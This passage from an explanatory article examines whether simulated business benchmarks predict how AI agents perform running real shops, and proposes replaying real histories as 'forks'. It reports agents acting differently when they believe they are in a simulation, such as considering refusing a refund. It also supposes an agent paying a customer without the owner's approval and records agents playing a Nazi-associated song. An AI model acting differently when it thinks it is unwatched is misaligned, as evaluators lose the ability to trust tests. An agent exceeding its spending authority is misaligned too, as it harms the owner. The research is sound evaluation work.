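observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the real results)

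Reliability is the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement. Business Arena's rankings from separate sets of five runs had a correlation of 0.90. If reliability for single shops were 0.5, which is only a guess, a true correlation of 0.8 between Business Arena and shop results would appear as about 0.54. A study with five shops could easily fail to detect this correlation.

The studies of customer service and sales agents offer only indirect evidence. Those that compared simulated customers with people kept the agent the same, and Tannenbaum's trial with paying customers had only two agents. None of these studies compares a ranking of several business-running agents with their real results, or tests whether question-answering scores would have predicted those results just as well.

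There is one hint that Vending-Bench measures something that exams don't. When Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, Andon Labs suspected the harness. Petersson now points to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, which he says describes removing part of the training meant to develop business skills. If that caused the drop, Vending-Bench is sensitive to a skill that doesn't simply improve with general ability, but nobody has established which explanation is correct. Even if Petersson is right, a skill that models can learn by practising simulated business may not help in a real one.

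### When an agent thinks nobody is real

Simulation awareness makes it harder to show that simulated results predict real ones, because an agent may behave differently in a simulation for reasons unrelated to its ability. Petersson gives examples, such as a run in which Claude Fable considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated, but doesn't report how often this happens.

The simplest measure would be the share of runs in which an agent writes that it is in a simulation. This would probably underestimate how often agents suspect a test, since they may not write it down. It also wouldn't show whether the suspicion changed an agent's behavior, because an agent that calls its customers simulated may still pay every refund.

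Comparing runs in which an agent mentions a simulation with runs in which it doesn't would also fail to show whether suspecting a simulation changes its decisions, because a supplier's strange behavior could cause both the suspicion and the change. A better experiment would start many runs from the same point and tell a random half of the agents that the customers are simulated. If 40 of 50 agents paid a refund without this message and 20 of 50 paid it with the message, the message would have lowered the refund rate from 80% to 40%. An agent that already suspected a simulation would respond less to the message, so the experiment could underestimate the effect of suspicion.

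Using a real business doesn't completely remove the problem, because an agent whose customers ask for a Cybertruck and a seat on the board might reasonably conclude that someone is testing it. Andon Labs has said that it may move its machines to less hostile places if models become aware of how unusual their situation is.

### Replaying a real shop's history

Petersson's answer is to build simulations from real operating histories. Researchers choose a moment in a real business, such as when an awkward request arrives. They copy the agent's tools and its messages, notes and files up to that moment, then continue in a simulation, which he calls a *fork*. The copied agent has the records from months of real work, and researchers can give it the same request as often as they like.

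Andon Labs tried this with one of its agent-run radio stations. A listener asked for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and the Gemini-based agent played it. A single incident doesn't show how likely the mistake was, so Andon Labs made copies of the station run by four different models and gave each model the same request 25 times.

| Model | Share of trials in which it played the song |
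|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | just over 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Zero in 25 trials is not conclusive, though, because a model that played the song 11% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never playing it in 25 trials. In some trials, Gemini's output mentioned the song's history and the need for care, and Gemini then played the song. It would probably have passed a question-answering test of whether it recognized the problem.

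Petersson reports that agents in forks seem much less aware of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. During his talk, he asked a copy of Luna whether it was in a simulation, and it answered that it was running a real shop on Union Street. This is weak evidence, because an agent that suspected a test could give the same answer. Agents may also become more aware of the simulation as the simulated part of the run gets longer.

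Forks have two further limits. All the models start with the history of whichever agent ran the business. GPT-5.5 might have built up a different audience, one that never asked for that song, so the table shows how it handles another agent's situation, not how often it would get into such trouble itself. The counterparts are also simulated after the fork. Liang Chen's study of matchmaking conversations used much the same method, and its simulated parents were too interested in buying. A fork is therefore more convincing for a single decision, such as whether to play a song or pay a refund, than for a year of sales.

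The kettle shop's owner could use a fork to test a new model before she switches to it. She would take the record of a day when a customer demanded $90 while she was away, and have the new model handle that day 25 times. If it paid without her approval in five of those runs, she would know to tighten its limits first.

Researchers could also use operating histories to test the simulated customers. They could copy Andon Market as it stood each Monday, let the same model run a simulated week, and compare the simulated sales with the shop's actual sales that week. One shop would provide about fifty comparisons a year. If the simulated sales were consistently higher, the researchers would know that the simulated customers were too eager to buy, and by how much.
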